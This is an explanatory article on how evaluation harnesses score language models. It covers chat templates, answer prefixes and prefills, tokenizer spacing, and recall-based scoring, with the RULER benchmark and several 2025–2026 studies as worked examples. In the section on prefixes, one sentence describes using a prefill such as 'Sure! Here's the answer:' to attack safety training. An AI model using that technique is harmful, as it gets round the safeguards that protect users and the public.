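# Answer prefixes, chat templates and recall-based scoring in automated tests of language models

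## How a test harness turns a reply into a score

A language model is a program that continues text, so it can answer a question presented in a suitable form. To compare models, researchers give each one the same set of questions, called a benchmark, and report the percentage it gets right. Benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of questions, so people rarely read all the replies. Instead, they use an evaluation harness, which is software that sends the questions to a model, collects the replies and computes a score.

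The score depends on the harness as well as on the model. The harness wraps each question in a chat template, the exact pattern of special tokens and role labels that the model was trained to use for conversations. The tester may add an answer prefix, fixed words such as "Answer:" that lead into the answer. A scoring rule then compares the reply with the reference answer, the string or strings that the test counts as correct. Any one of these settings can lower the score of a model that can answer the question, and the loss may differ between models.

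Scoring rules are often crude because one answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic judges of whether two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are what the test is supposed to measure. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Testers can limit the permitted answers so that a simple program can check them, most often by asking multiple-choice questions. Otherwise, they can have a second model, known as a model grader, judge the answers, or pay people to do so.

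### The RULER benchmark

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models use very long inputs. The usual test at the time, the "needle in a haystack", planted one fact in a long, irrelevant text and ended with a question about it. Most models passed almost perfectly, so the team at NVIDIA built 13 harder or more varied tasks. Eight are needle retrieval tasks, some with decoy needles or several needles to find. Another requires the model to follow a chain of variable assignments (X2 = X1, X3 = X2) back to a value. In two others, the model must find the most frequent words in a long list, and in the last two, it must answer an ordinary reading question whose source paragraph is placed among unrelated ones. Most of the material is synthetic, so the testers can set its length at will and the model has little chance of answering from memory.

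Each model is tested on 500 examples of each task at each of six input lengths, for a total of 39,000 examples. The lengths are 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Hsieh and colleagues picked tasks that most models handle decently at 4K to see whether performance holds up as the input grows.

*RULER* describes all three settings in a short passage of its method section. It uses each model's own chat template. To keep models from refusing to answer or adding explanations, it adds an answer prefix to the input and gives credit according to whether the target string is present in the output, a rule it calls recall-based accuracy. The paper acknowledges that its tests of prompt robustness were only preliminary. The benchmark is still in use, and its code page now lists newer models such as Qwen3 and EXAONE 4.0, with figures from other teams' papers.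 Those figures are comparable with the rest only if the other teams kept the same settings.

### One question, from dataset to average

Biderman and colleagues maintain a harness called lm-evaluation-harness. Its *Concepts & Architecture* page traces a question's path from dataset to task, request, model, response, filter, scorer and finally result. RULER has its own code, but its questions follow much the same path.

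In the simplest retrieval task, the code inserts a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" into a long series of essays. It then adds the question "What is the special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text?" after the essays. The reference answer in this example is 12345, though the actual test items use seven-digit numbers.

The harness then puts this text into the format that suits the model. A base model, trained only to continue text, can take the prompt as plain text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests in a conversation format, so the harness puts its prompt in the chat template. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, so the harness later has to find the answer in the output.

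A tokenizer splits the finished prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate a reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it meets a stopping condition or a length limit. RULER uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so removes the randomness of sampling.

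Many harnesses next extract the final answer from a longer reply, usually with a text pattern. An example on lm-evaluation-harness's *Filters* page looks for the words "The answer is" and keeps the number that follows. In July 2025, lm-evaluation-harness's developers added an option for reasoning models that strips the reasoning text before extraction. RULER can skip extraction because its scoring rule looks for the expected number anywhere in the reply.

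The harness then compares the reply, or the answer extracted from it, with a reference answer. The common strict rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the two are equal. Harnesses often lightly clean up the text first. The options on lm-evaluation-harness's *Scoring & Metrics* page include ignoring case, ignoring punctuation, and deleting chosen characters such as commas and dollar signs. A complete task definition can be very short. The example on lm-evaluation-harness's *Your First Task* page, for a set of school mathematics problems, has a prompt of the form "Question: … Answer:", an instruction to stop at the first blank line, and exact match averaged over all problems.

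The last step is to average the task scores. RULER takes the plain mean of 13 tasks at each length, so the eight retrieval tasks carry eight thirteenths of the weight. At 128K tokens, GPT-4 averaged 84.8 on the retrieval tasks, 99.6 on variable tracking, 79.7 on the two word-frequency tasks and 59.0 on the two reading tasks. The overall mean is 81.2, which Hsieh and colleagues report in their main table. A setting that disturbed only the reading tasks would barely change this mean.

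### Generated text or option probabilities

RULER has to work with generated text, because the answer could be any seven-digit number. A multiple-choice question allows a different method, in which the model writes nothing at all. The harness reads off how probable the model makes each option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. For an option y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, after a prompt x, Biderman and colleagues give the quantity as

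log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

The scored option can be a single letter or the full text of the answer. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared test of models' knowledge of Arabic and Islamic culture, shows the model all the choices and scores only the letters, so the length of an answer cannot affect its score. When a harness scores full answers, length can change which option wins. Suppose one option has a single token with probability 0.3, and another has two tokens with probability 0.5 each. The second option has a total probability of 0.25 and loses because it is longer. Dividing each option's log-probability by its number of tokens reverses the result. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of higher mathematics questions with three options each, applies this correction.

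The two methods can disagree about the same model on the same question. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives "The" a probability of 0.50, "B" 0.20, "A" 0.10 and the other letters less. The probability method records B. Greedy generation starts with "The", so the score depends on how the sentence continues and whether the extraction pattern matches it. Scoring by probability avoids extraction errors, but it prevents a reasoning model from reasoning before it answers if the harness reads the letter probabilities straight after the question.

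Whether a harness scores probabilities or generated text often depends on access. Many commercial interfaces do not reveal the probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues point out. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore scored models with public weights by probability and closed models by generated text, so a comparison between the two groups is partly a comparison between two methods. The choice also depends on the stage of training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), probability scoring is more common for models still in their first phase of training, while exact match on generated text is standard afterwards. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, runs a multiple-choice test by calling the model for a reply and scoring the letter it chose.

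Even within the probability method, the layout of the question can greatly change a model's score. GPT-NeoX-20B, an early base model, scored 72.4% on the easy part of a school science test when Biderman and colleagues measured the probability of each full answer without listing the options. When they listed the options and measured the probability of each letter, it scored 26.5%, about the same as guessing. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, report a similar fall for OPT 175B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, from 79.1% with each option in its own prompt to 30.2% with all options together. Their comparison is less clean because the second prompt also contained five worked examples and the first had none. Neither layout is neutral, since both of these models are old and newer ones handle lettered options better. In the same tests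 by Biderman and colleagues, Mistral-7B scored 72.4% on the harder science questions with letters and 50.1% without them.

### What scoring errors do to the result

In the magic number example, a model that can find 12345 in the text might reply "12345" or "The text gives the magic number for long-context as 12345." It might also decline, with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with hidden numbers." Exact match on the whole reply gives credit only for the first. Extraction with the pattern "The answer is" would still miss the second, which lacks those words.

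The second and third replies scored zero for different reasons. The second is correct, but it didn't match the rule. A rule that searched the whole reply for the number would have given it credit. The third contains no answer, so no reasonable rule would give it credit unless the tester changed what the model writes.

A short formula keeps these causes apart. Let c be the true share of replies that are correct. Let r be the share of correct replies that the rule wrongly rejects, and w the share of incorrect replies that it wrongly credits. Credit comes from the correct replies that survive the rule and from the incorrect ones that slip through:

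measured accuracy = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)w

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for model graders, but the algebra applies to any grader. It assumes that every reply is either right or wrong. Partial credit, which RULER gives when a question has several target strings, requires a longer expression.

The measured score is too high when c is below w/(r + w) and too low when c is above it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, r is 0.1 and w is 0.3, so the score overstates the accuracy of models below 0.75 and understates it for models above. A strict string rule often accepts almost no wrong replies, which puts w close to zero. The score can then only be too low, by about c × r, the share of all replies that are correct but marked wrong.

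Such a rule can rank two models in the wrong order, even with w = 0 for both. Model A answers 80% of the questions correctly but often gives explanations with its answers, and the rule rejects a fifth of its correct replies. Its score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Model B answers 70% correctly in a terse style, and the rule rejects 2% of its correct replies, so it scores 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686. Model A scores 4.6 points below Model B, although its true accuracy is 10 points higher. Model B leads whenever the rule rejects more than 14.25% of Model A's correct replies.

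The ranking reverses only when the scoring rule's error rates differ between the two models. If r and w are the same for both, measured accuracy equals w + (1 − r − w)c, which rises with c as long as r + w is below 1, so the gap between the models shrinks but their order stays the same. For example, if the rule rejected a fifth of each model's correct replies, A would still lead by 8 points. A strict rule is therefore acceptable for ranking if it is equally strict with every model, but a rule that depends on wording rarely is, because models phrase their replies differently.

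*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows the mechanism in real data, comparing prompts rather than models. Crayton's automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. It agreed with the reference labels on 92.4% of 288 replies, but the share of harmless replies it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These rates are rough, with 48 replies per prompt, and the reference labels came from another language model. In a separate set of 300 matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference labels. None of the comparisons he checked in that set changed sign, so the data show that the scorer distorted differences between prompts, but not that it reversed any.

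RULER compares a model's scores at different input lengths. A model might find the number 95% of the time at every length but give wordier replies as the input grows. If exact match rejected none of its correct replies at 4K tokens but 10% of them at 128K (r = 0 and r = 0.10), its score would fall from 95% to 85.5%, which would look like a failure to use long inputs. An answer prefix that discourages explanations guards against this, as does a scoring rule that tolerates them.

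Chat templates and answer prefixes act before the model replies, so they can change c. A model that would have refused may now answer, or one that would have answered may produce nonsense. They can also change r, since a reply in a different form may be easier or harder for the rule to parse. The scoring rule acts on finished text and can change only r and w. A tester who has saved the replies can therefore measure the effect of a new rule by regrading them, but must run the model again to measure the effect of a new template or prefix.

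## Chat templates and what happens when they are missing or wrong

A chat template is a rule that turns a list of messages into one string of text. Each message has a role, usually system, user or assistant, and some content. The template puts the special tokens and role labels from the model's training around the content. The result is still an ordinary sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide points out, and the model continues it as it would any other text. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and maintains Transformers, a widely used software library for running them.)

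A special token is a single vocabulary entry that marks structure, such as the end of a message. Developers store the template with the tokenizer, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*, so software can apply it without the tester having to know it. Guessing the template from a model's base model doesn't work. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a pair of instruction tags around each user message, while Zephyr's puts a role marker before every message.

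### One question in three formats

For the RULER question about the magic number, the harness starts with one user message containing the long text followed by the question. To test the model on raw text, the harness sends only that content, perhaps with "Answer:" on a new line. A chat template adds several pieces around the content. The table describes them for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, following the patterns that *Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026) lists for five models.

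| Position in the string | Raw text | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the sequence | Nothing | Nothing | A start-of-text token |
| System message, if there is one | Nothing | A start-of-message token, the word "system", a line break, the instructions, an end-of-message token | The word "system" between two header tokens, two line breaks, the instructions, an end-of-turn token |
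| Opening of the user turn | Nothing | A start-of-message token, the word "user", a line break | The word "user" between two header tokens, two line breaks |
| Content | Long text and question | The same | The same |
| End of the user turn | Nothing | An end-of-message token, a line break | An end-of-turn token |
| Opening of the assistant turn | Nothing, or "Answer:" | A start-of-message token, the word "assistant", a line break | The word "assistant" between two header tokens, two line breaks |

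The model's reply begins after the last row. In training, every reply ended with the same closing token as the user's message, so the model learned to produce that token when it finishes, and the software stops there. Other templates are simpler. DeepSeek-7B-Chat's template marks each of the two roles with a plain word and a colon. Mistral's has no assistant marker, and the reply comes directly after the tag that closes the user's message.

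### Why the format changes the reply

Training on conversations adjusts the model's probabilities for text in this pattern. Write x for the user's message, T(x) for the same message inside the template, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of a good reply. For each example, training lowers the quantity

loss = −log p(y₁ | T(x)) − log p(y₂ | T(x), y₁) − …

A test on raw text instead uses p(y | x), which conversation training never adjusted directly. The model's behaviour then depends on how far that training carries over to raw text, and on what the model learned earlier from web pages and books, where a question may be followed by an answer, another question or a list of options.

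After the bare magic number question, a plausible continuation is another question about the same text. Adding "Answer:" makes the string resemble a page of a quiz, so a number becomes the likely next item. The model may then continue the quiz, since nothing in the string marks the end of an answer. After the assistant marker, the model is likely to begin like a typical training reply, perhaps with a full sentence that repeats the question.

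A chat template can raise or lower the score. It makes an instruction-tuned model more likely to answer and then stop, which raises the share of correct replies. It also makes the model more likely to add conversational explanations and worked steps, which can lose credit under a strict scoring rule or a tight length limit.

### Common faults and their symptoms

Leaving out the chat template produces replies that extend the question, run on after the answer, or invent new questions. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems as raw text, preceded by one solved example. A model could answer the problem and then start an extra, incomplete answer. A rule that reads the last answer would have graded the incomplete one, so they cut each reply after its first complete answer.

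Using another model's template can be worse than using none. A marker that is a single token for one model may be missing from another's vocabulary, so the tokenizer breaks it into ordinary letters and punctuation. The model then receives a message surrounded by strange symbols, with no recognisable turns. Hugging Face warns of "drastically worse performance" from the wrong control tokens but gives no figures. The wrong template can also be applied by accident. According to the *User Guide* of lmms-eval, a harness for models that also handle images and other media, the software uses a default template when a model has none, so a base model could receive markers it was not trained on.

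A doubled start token occurs when the chat template writes a start token into the string and the tokenizer adds another while converting the string to tokens. Hugging Face advises testers to apply the template and tokenize in one call, or to stop the tokenizer from adding its own special tokens. The fault is hard to spot because the model's replies may look normal and the second start token appears only in the final list of tokens, not in the printed prompt.

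If the assistant marker is missing, the string ends after the user's message and nothing marks the start of the model's turn. The model may then continue the user's message, adding "Please reply with the number only" to the magic number question instead of replying with the number. The setting that adds the marker is off in some uses, such as training, where the data already contain the reply. A tester who copies code from a training script can therefore lose the marker. The setting makes no difference with a template like Mistral's, which has no assistant marker.

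Many benchmarks show the model several solved questions before the real one. The harness can make each example question a user turn and each example answer an assistant turn, so the prompt contains several brief assistant replies. If it packs everything into one user message instead, the prompt contains no example of how the assistant replies, and the model may answer at length or comment on the examples.

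A harness can also put parts of the worked examples in the wrong chat roles. Until version 0.4.12, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) put the example answers for MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test, in the user's role whenever a tester applied a chat template. The release notes of 11 May 2026 list the correction but not its effect on scores. MMLU-Pro results obtained with a chat template and worked examples before the correction may not be comparable with later ones.

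Finally, a template may add instructions or turn on features that the tester didn't ask for. Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system message when the tester supplies none, so two testers who both "use the native template" can send different instructions. Templates for some reasoning models can also turn on a reasoning mode. If this mode is on when the harness scores multiple-choice questions by probability, the harness measures the probabilities of the answer letters before the model has reasoned, so the May 2026 release blocks that combination. It also requires testers who turn reasoning on to specify the marker that ends it, so that the harness can remove the reasoning before grading. Sutawika and colleagues report that configurations that broke these rules had previously failed silently.

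### What the harnesses do by default

In lm-evaluation-harness, the chat template is off by default. The *Chat Templates* page describes a command-line flag that turns it on, and the *CLI Reference* adds that the tester can name a particular template if the model has several. The default suits base models, for which the research group EleutherAI first built the harness. If the tester forgets the flag with an instruction-tuned model, the harness gives the model raw text and still produces a valid-looking score. The *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* page lists the flag first among the things to check when such a model does worse than expected.

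Besides adding the markers, turning the flag on makes the harness put worked examples into separate turns, unless the tester disables this, and drop the space it would otherwise place between the question and the answer. If the task's prompt ends in "Answer:", that word stays at the end of the user's message, and the assistant marker comes between it and the reply. In raw text, the answer directly follows "Answer:", so the word functions differently in the two modes, even though the task definition is the same. A separate setting places words inside the assistant turn, where the model continues them as its own.

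Older scores for chat models need particular care because the harness did not always support chat templates. Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* describes a time when only an experimental branch did. Testers using the standard version at that time gave chat models raw text unless they changed the code or built the format into the task.

NVIDIA's *lm evaluation harness* page lists two versions of ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and only the one with "chat" in its name applies a chat template. The example configuration for school mathematics in NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* explicitly turns on both the template and separate turns. Testers usually can't choose whether to apply a template when they use commercial chat services, because these services accept a list of messages and apply the template on their own servers.

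The name of a harness doesn't show which format a model received. Hsieh and colleagues ran RULER with each model's own template, but it is also available as a task in lm-evaluation-harness, where a tester who keeps the defaults would send raw text. The quickest way to check the format is to have the harness print the first few finished prompts before a run.

### Experiments with the template on and off

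Two papers from 2026 compared native templates with other formats in their appendices, and both kept the other format because it scored higher. Westerhoff and colleagues were replicating an earlier study on skipping and repeating a model's layers, and needed a reliable way to test mathematics. They asked for only the final answer, inside a LaTeX box command, and limited each reply to 50 tokens. Their prompt included one solved example, "What is 1+1?" They ran 200 questions per model with the same wording, both as raw text and inside the native template, where the example and the real question shared one user message.

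All six models scored lower with the template, by between 0.5 and 39 percentage points. Qwen3-8B had the smallest drop, one question out of 200, and Qwen2.5-3B dropped by four questions. But Qwen3-32B fell from 40.0% to 1.0% and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 20.5% to 2.5%, which are drops too large to be due to chance.

A loss that large in school and competition mathematics probably does not mean that the template made the model worse at mathematics. Westerhoff and colleagues also tried other prompts on 10,000 questions, including one that used the native template but put the solved example in separate turns. The table shows both comparisons in percent correct.

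| Model | Raw text, 200 questions | Template, example inside the user message, 200 questions | Raw text, 10,000 questions | Template, example in separate turns, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
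| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

With separate turns, LLaMA's 18-point loss shrinks to less than half a point, and Qwen3-32B gains 16.6 points from the templated prompt. The comparison on 10,000 questions is less strict, since the templated prompt also had different wording and a different grading program. It still shows that "template on" can mean very different tests, since two arrangements of the native template gave Qwen3-32B the lowest and highest scores in the table.

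The solved example matters because it shows the model what form of answer to give. With the wording, template and grader unchanged, adding the example in separate turns raised Qwen3-8B's score from 5.1% to 30.0%, and the share of its replies without a boxed answer fell from 91.2% to 6.9%. Qwen2.5-7B already boxed every answer without the example, and its score stayed at 35.0%.

The 50-token limit made these failures lower the score more, because a model that begins to reason runs out of tokens before it reaches the box. Qwen3-32B often did this even on raw text. On the second hardest of five levels, it scored 16.6% with 50 tokens, 57.6% with 512 and 70.6% with 1,024. Westerhoff and colleagues don't report how many templated replies lacked a box in the run that scored 1.0%, but cut-off reasoning is the most likely cause of that score. Their result is good evidence against using a native template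 with a tight limit and no example turns, but much weaker evidence against native templates in general.

*CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) compared the native template of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B with the Alpaca format, a plain-text layout with headings for the instruction and the response, on two task collections, keeping the other settings the same. On TRACE-8, eight tasks that range from classifying opinions to completing code, the mean score was 0.31 in the Alpaca format and 0.21 in the native template. The native template did not score higher on any of the eight tasks, and its scores were furthest behind on code completion, science questions and two sets of arithmetic problems, where the answer has to take a fixed form.

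Even in the better format, Gemma scored only 0.35 on the science questions and 0.05 and 0.07 on the arithmetic. Celik and colleagues take the arithmetic scores as a sign that the model needs further training. Scoring that rejects correct answers in the wrong form would also produce low scores, and the paper gives no count of such replies. The fall from 0.31 to 0.21 could therefore come from worse answers, correct answers that the scoring didn't recognise, or both.

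In their other collection, CITB-19, the average hides a large effect of the template. They scored its 19 dialogue tasks by how much the reply's wording overlaps with a reference text. The means were almost equal, at 0.34 for the Alpaca template and 0.35 for the native one. But with the native template, scores fell by 0.4 to 0.8 on tasks that ask for free text and rose by about as much on tasks that ask for a label or a choice.

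Templates have helped on open-ended questions. *The Price of Format* (2025) gave fine-tuned models 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Each model wrote 32 replies per question, and a separate model trained to rate replies picked the best. The full chat template led to better answers than minimal prompts. A plain natural-language instruction without special tokens did better still, so much of the benefit may come from telling the model clearly what to do. The comparison used only the best of 32 replies, so it is weak evidence of how often a single reply goes wrong.

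Unlike chat models, base models have had no conversation training for a template to match. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models do better at mathematics without a template. A score measured with a template can therefore understate a base model's ability before further training, which matters for disputed claims about gains from reinforcement learning.

These experiments show that using a chat template can change a score by more than the gap between a weak model and a strong one. They don't support a general rule that templates raise or lower scores, because the tasks, graders and length limits differ too much. Even for one model, moving a single example changed whether the template raised or lowered the score.

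### Is each model's own template the fair choice?

Testers who compare several models must choose whether to send them all identical text or, as RULER does, to put the text in the format each model was trained on.

One reason to test an instruction-tuned model with its native template is that people who talk to it through a chat service reach it through that template, so a test on raw text measures behaviour that they rarely see. Chowdhury and colleagues add that a malformed prompt can corrupt the output that automatic checks rely on. They applied each model's official template throughout and did not test the models without it.

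Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, argue instead for leaving out the template when comparing chat models with base models, because a base model can only continue text and a chat model should face the same task. Their evidence comes from a method that uses models' replies to predict whether two models are related, for example because one is a fine-tuned version of the other. Leaving out the template raised the accuracy of these predictions by 1 to 3 points. This is weak evidence, because the test set held only about 33 pairs of models, so one pair changes the accuracy by about 3 points, and the results varied by about 5 points between runs. The experiment also didn't measure whether any model answered questions correctly.

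A stronger argument for identical text doesn't depend on that experiment. If two models receive the same string, a difference in their scores cannot come from a difference in the input. Identical input is especially useful for measuring what fine-tuning did to a base model. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) uses plain prompts for that reason when it compares how well base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ordering. It then repeats the test with Qwen's chat template. The instruction-tuned model scored higher than the base model at every size in both formats, although the margin statistic for two of the tuned models was much larger with the template.

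Even with identical text, models do not have an equal chance to earn credit. Westerhoff and colleagues began with a raw-text prompt from the earlier study. It had no solved example and asked for the answer in a box, with the placeholder "ANSWER" inside it. Given the same strings, 99.5% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies contained no box, compared with 0.3% of Qwen1.5-MoE's. Qwen3-8B nearly always produced a box, but in 43.8% of its replies it copied the placeholder instead of giving an answer. When format failures are this unequal, a ranking of the models can reverse.

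The wording of a shared prompt also favours some models over others. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) searched for the best single wording for each dataset and found that it was the same across models on only about 30% of the datasets. The study concerns instruction wording rather than chat markers, but its result means that a supposedly neutral prompt probably suits some models better than others.

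Native templates don't remove the problem either. Westerhoff and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which is about a tenth the size, in four main set-ups. On raw text, LLaMA scored higher without an example (19.4% to 0.5%), and Qwen scored higher with one (34.8% to 19.2%). In native templates, LLaMA scored higher when the example was packed into the user message (2.5% to 1.0%, a difference of three questions), and Qwen scored higher when the example was in separate turns (51.4% to 18.8%). Either model can therefore rank first, whether a test gives both models identical text or uses each model's native format. The order depends on whether the prompt gets Qwen to state its answer within 50 tokens.

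The term "native" also doesn't identify one exact template. A native template may or may not include a default system message and a reasoning mode, and developers revise their templates after release. A change log for Google's Gemma 4, which Palo Alto Networks reproduces, lists several corrections to the official chat template, including one to the balance of its turn markers. Two teams using the developer's template a few months apart could therefore send the model different text.

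The native template is still the better starting point for comparing instruction-tuned models as people use them, because it removes one known mismatch between training and test. The tester should leave enough room for the reply, put example turns in the right roles, and record the template version and system message. Plain text is a reasonable main condition for comparing a base model with its tuned version, with a templated run of the tuned model beside it. In both cases, the tester should count each model's replies that contain no gradable answer. If one model has 2% of them and another has 40%, the comparison is unfair whichever template was used. A possible remedy is to use the better format for each model, but the tester should choose it using separate questions, because picking the higher of two scores on the test itself inflates the result.

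## Answer prefixes and how they steer the reply

After the assistant marker, a model starts its reply with the most probable words. A tester who wants a bare number or letter can influence this opening with an instruction, a cue or a prefill. Cues and prefills are easy to confuse because the same words can serve as either.

An instruction is a request in the user's message, such as "Reply with the number only" after RULER's magic number question. A cue is a word such as "Answer:" at the end of the user's message. The assistant marker comes between the cue and the reply, so the model can still open with an apology. A prefill is text placed after the assistant marker. If it reads "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is", the model receives those words as the start of its own reply and can only continue them.

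On chat services that allow it, the tester creates a prefill by ending the message list with an unfinished assistant message. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefill ends with "it would be green because". This prefill determines the answer as well as its form. Some newer models, including Claude 4.6 and later, no longer accept prefills, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

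Without a chat template, lm-evaluation-harness puts the prefill at the end of the prompt, according to its *Task Configuration Reference*. A cue and a prefill are therefore the same thing on raw text.

### How a prefix changes the next token

A prefix changes the text that the model continues, not the model's weights. If a is the prefill, the first new token comes from p(y₁ | T(x), a) instead of p(y₁ | T(x)). Without a prefix, the reply may plausibly start with "The", "I", "Sorry" or the number itself. After "mentioned in the provided text is", a number fits, while an apology has a very low probability because it would break the sentence.

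The effect on the score follows from the same probabilities. If o stands for a possible opening, then

P(correct | T(x)) = Σ P(o | T(x)) × P(correct | T(x), o)

where the sum runs over all openings. A prefill replaces the whole sum with the single value P(correct | T(x), a). Suppose a model apologises with probability 0.3 and otherwise gives the right number with probability 0.9. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and a prefill that leads straight to the answer could raise it to 0.9. But if the model answers correctly only half the time after that particular prefill, the score falls to 0.5, even though the apologies have gone.

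Prefills make refusals unlikely but can't rule them out. A model can grammatically continue RULER's prefix with "is not given", or give a number and then take it back. Still, the effect is strong enough that people use prefills to attack safety training, by starting the model's reply to a forbidden request with something like "Sure! Here's the answer:".

### The space after the colon

A prefix that ends in a space can lower a score without any visible sign. Many tokenizers store a letter and the space before it as one token. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a leading space is token 423. The string "Answer: D" normally ends in token 423. If the prompt includes the space, the tokenizer makes it a separate token and the model has to continue with token 35. A separate space token followed by token 35 is unusual in ordinary text.

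*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the effect on 15 models by reading the option letters' probabilities after "Answer:", with the space either in the prompt or attached to the letter. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, every model scored 0.1 to 2.5 points higher with the space attached to the letter. This changed the leader from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (82.3 to Qwen 2.5 72B's 81.9) to Qwen 2.5 72B (83.2 to Llama's 82.6). The largest difference was on HellaSwag, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

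The fault depends on the tokenizer and on the form of the answer. When the options had numbers instead of letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% either way, because its tokenizer always splits the space from a digit. When the model reasoned before it answered, the effect shrank to half a point and was not statistically significant.

The simplest precaution is to end the prefix at the colon and let the model supply the space. Anthropic's 2025 documentation says that a prefill with a trailing space returns an error. Other software leaves the choice to the tester. The sample prefill on lm-evaluation-harness's *Chat Templates* page, "The answer is: ", ends in a space, so anyone who copies it should check the resulting tokens.

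### RULER's prefixes

Most of RULER's prefixes are the start of a sentence that repeats the question. The table lists the main ones, filled in with values from the examples, and shows whether the question specifies how many items to find.

| Task | Number of items stated in the question | Answer prefix, or its last words |
|---|---|---|
| One magic number | One | "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is" |
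| Several magic numbers for one word | Not stated | The same sentence in the plural, ending in "are" |
| Variable tracking | Not stated | "5 variables are assigned the value 12345, they are:" |
| Most common words in a list | Ten | "Answer: The top 10 words that appear most often in the list are:" |
| Most frequent coded words | Three | "the three most frequently appeared words are:" |
| Reading questions | One answer | "Answer:" |

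The variable-tracking question asks for all variables with a certain value, and the answer prefix adds that there are five. This may lead a model that would have stopped after three names to continue, and each further correct name earns credit. The effect could matter in practice, since Hsieh and colleagues found that Yi-34B often gave incomplete answers on very long inputs. However, the prompt also contains one worked example, which may already suggest how many names to expect, so the prefix's own contribution is uncertain. Stating the number also does not ensure that a model finds the names. With the same prefix, LongAlpaca scored only 8.5% on this task at 4K tokens.

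The position of the prefix varied by model. For Command-R, Phi-3 and most other open models, it followed the assistant marker, as a true prefill. Yi received raw text followed by the prefix. For GPT-4, Hsieh and colleagues used no assistant marker and put the prefix at the end of the question text, after two extra sentences asking for a direct answer without explanation. The prefix was therefore only a cue for GPT-4, which could still begin its reply differently.

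This difference probably did GPT-4 little harm on the easiest tasks. It scored 100% at every length on both of the simplest retrieval tasks, so refusals can't have lowered its score there. Extra words have little effect on the score when the rule looks for the target anywhere in the reply. On the harder tasks, where GPT-4 lost points as the input grew, the published scores can't be used to distinguish the effect of the prefix's position from a real difference in ability.

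### Two earlier uses of answer prefixes

Prefixes became a standard way to get a gradable answer before chat models were common. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used two. They started the answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model write its reasoning. They then gave the model the question and its reasoning, followed by a second prefix such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in the model's continuation as its answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, this method raised the score of text-davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned OpenAI model, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

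The score depended heavily on the wording of the opening prefix. It was 57.5% with "Let's think" alone, but 9.3% with "By using the fact that the earth is round," which was lower than with no reasoning prompt. The second prefix, which extracted the answer, was the same throughout, so these differences came mainly from the reasoning that the opening prefixes produced.

Small changes to the final prefix could also have large effects. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% after "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% after "The answer is" when it answered without reasoning first. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the grading program almost certainly found neither "yes" nor "no" in most of the replies after the first prefix. Adding "(Yes or No)" was meant to get answers in the right format, but it seems to have made them less common. On a multiple-choice test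 about dates, the model scored higher with the more specific prefix, at 49.3% against 33.6%. When the model reasoned first, the gaps shrank to 2.5 points on StrategyQA and 5.7 on the dates test.

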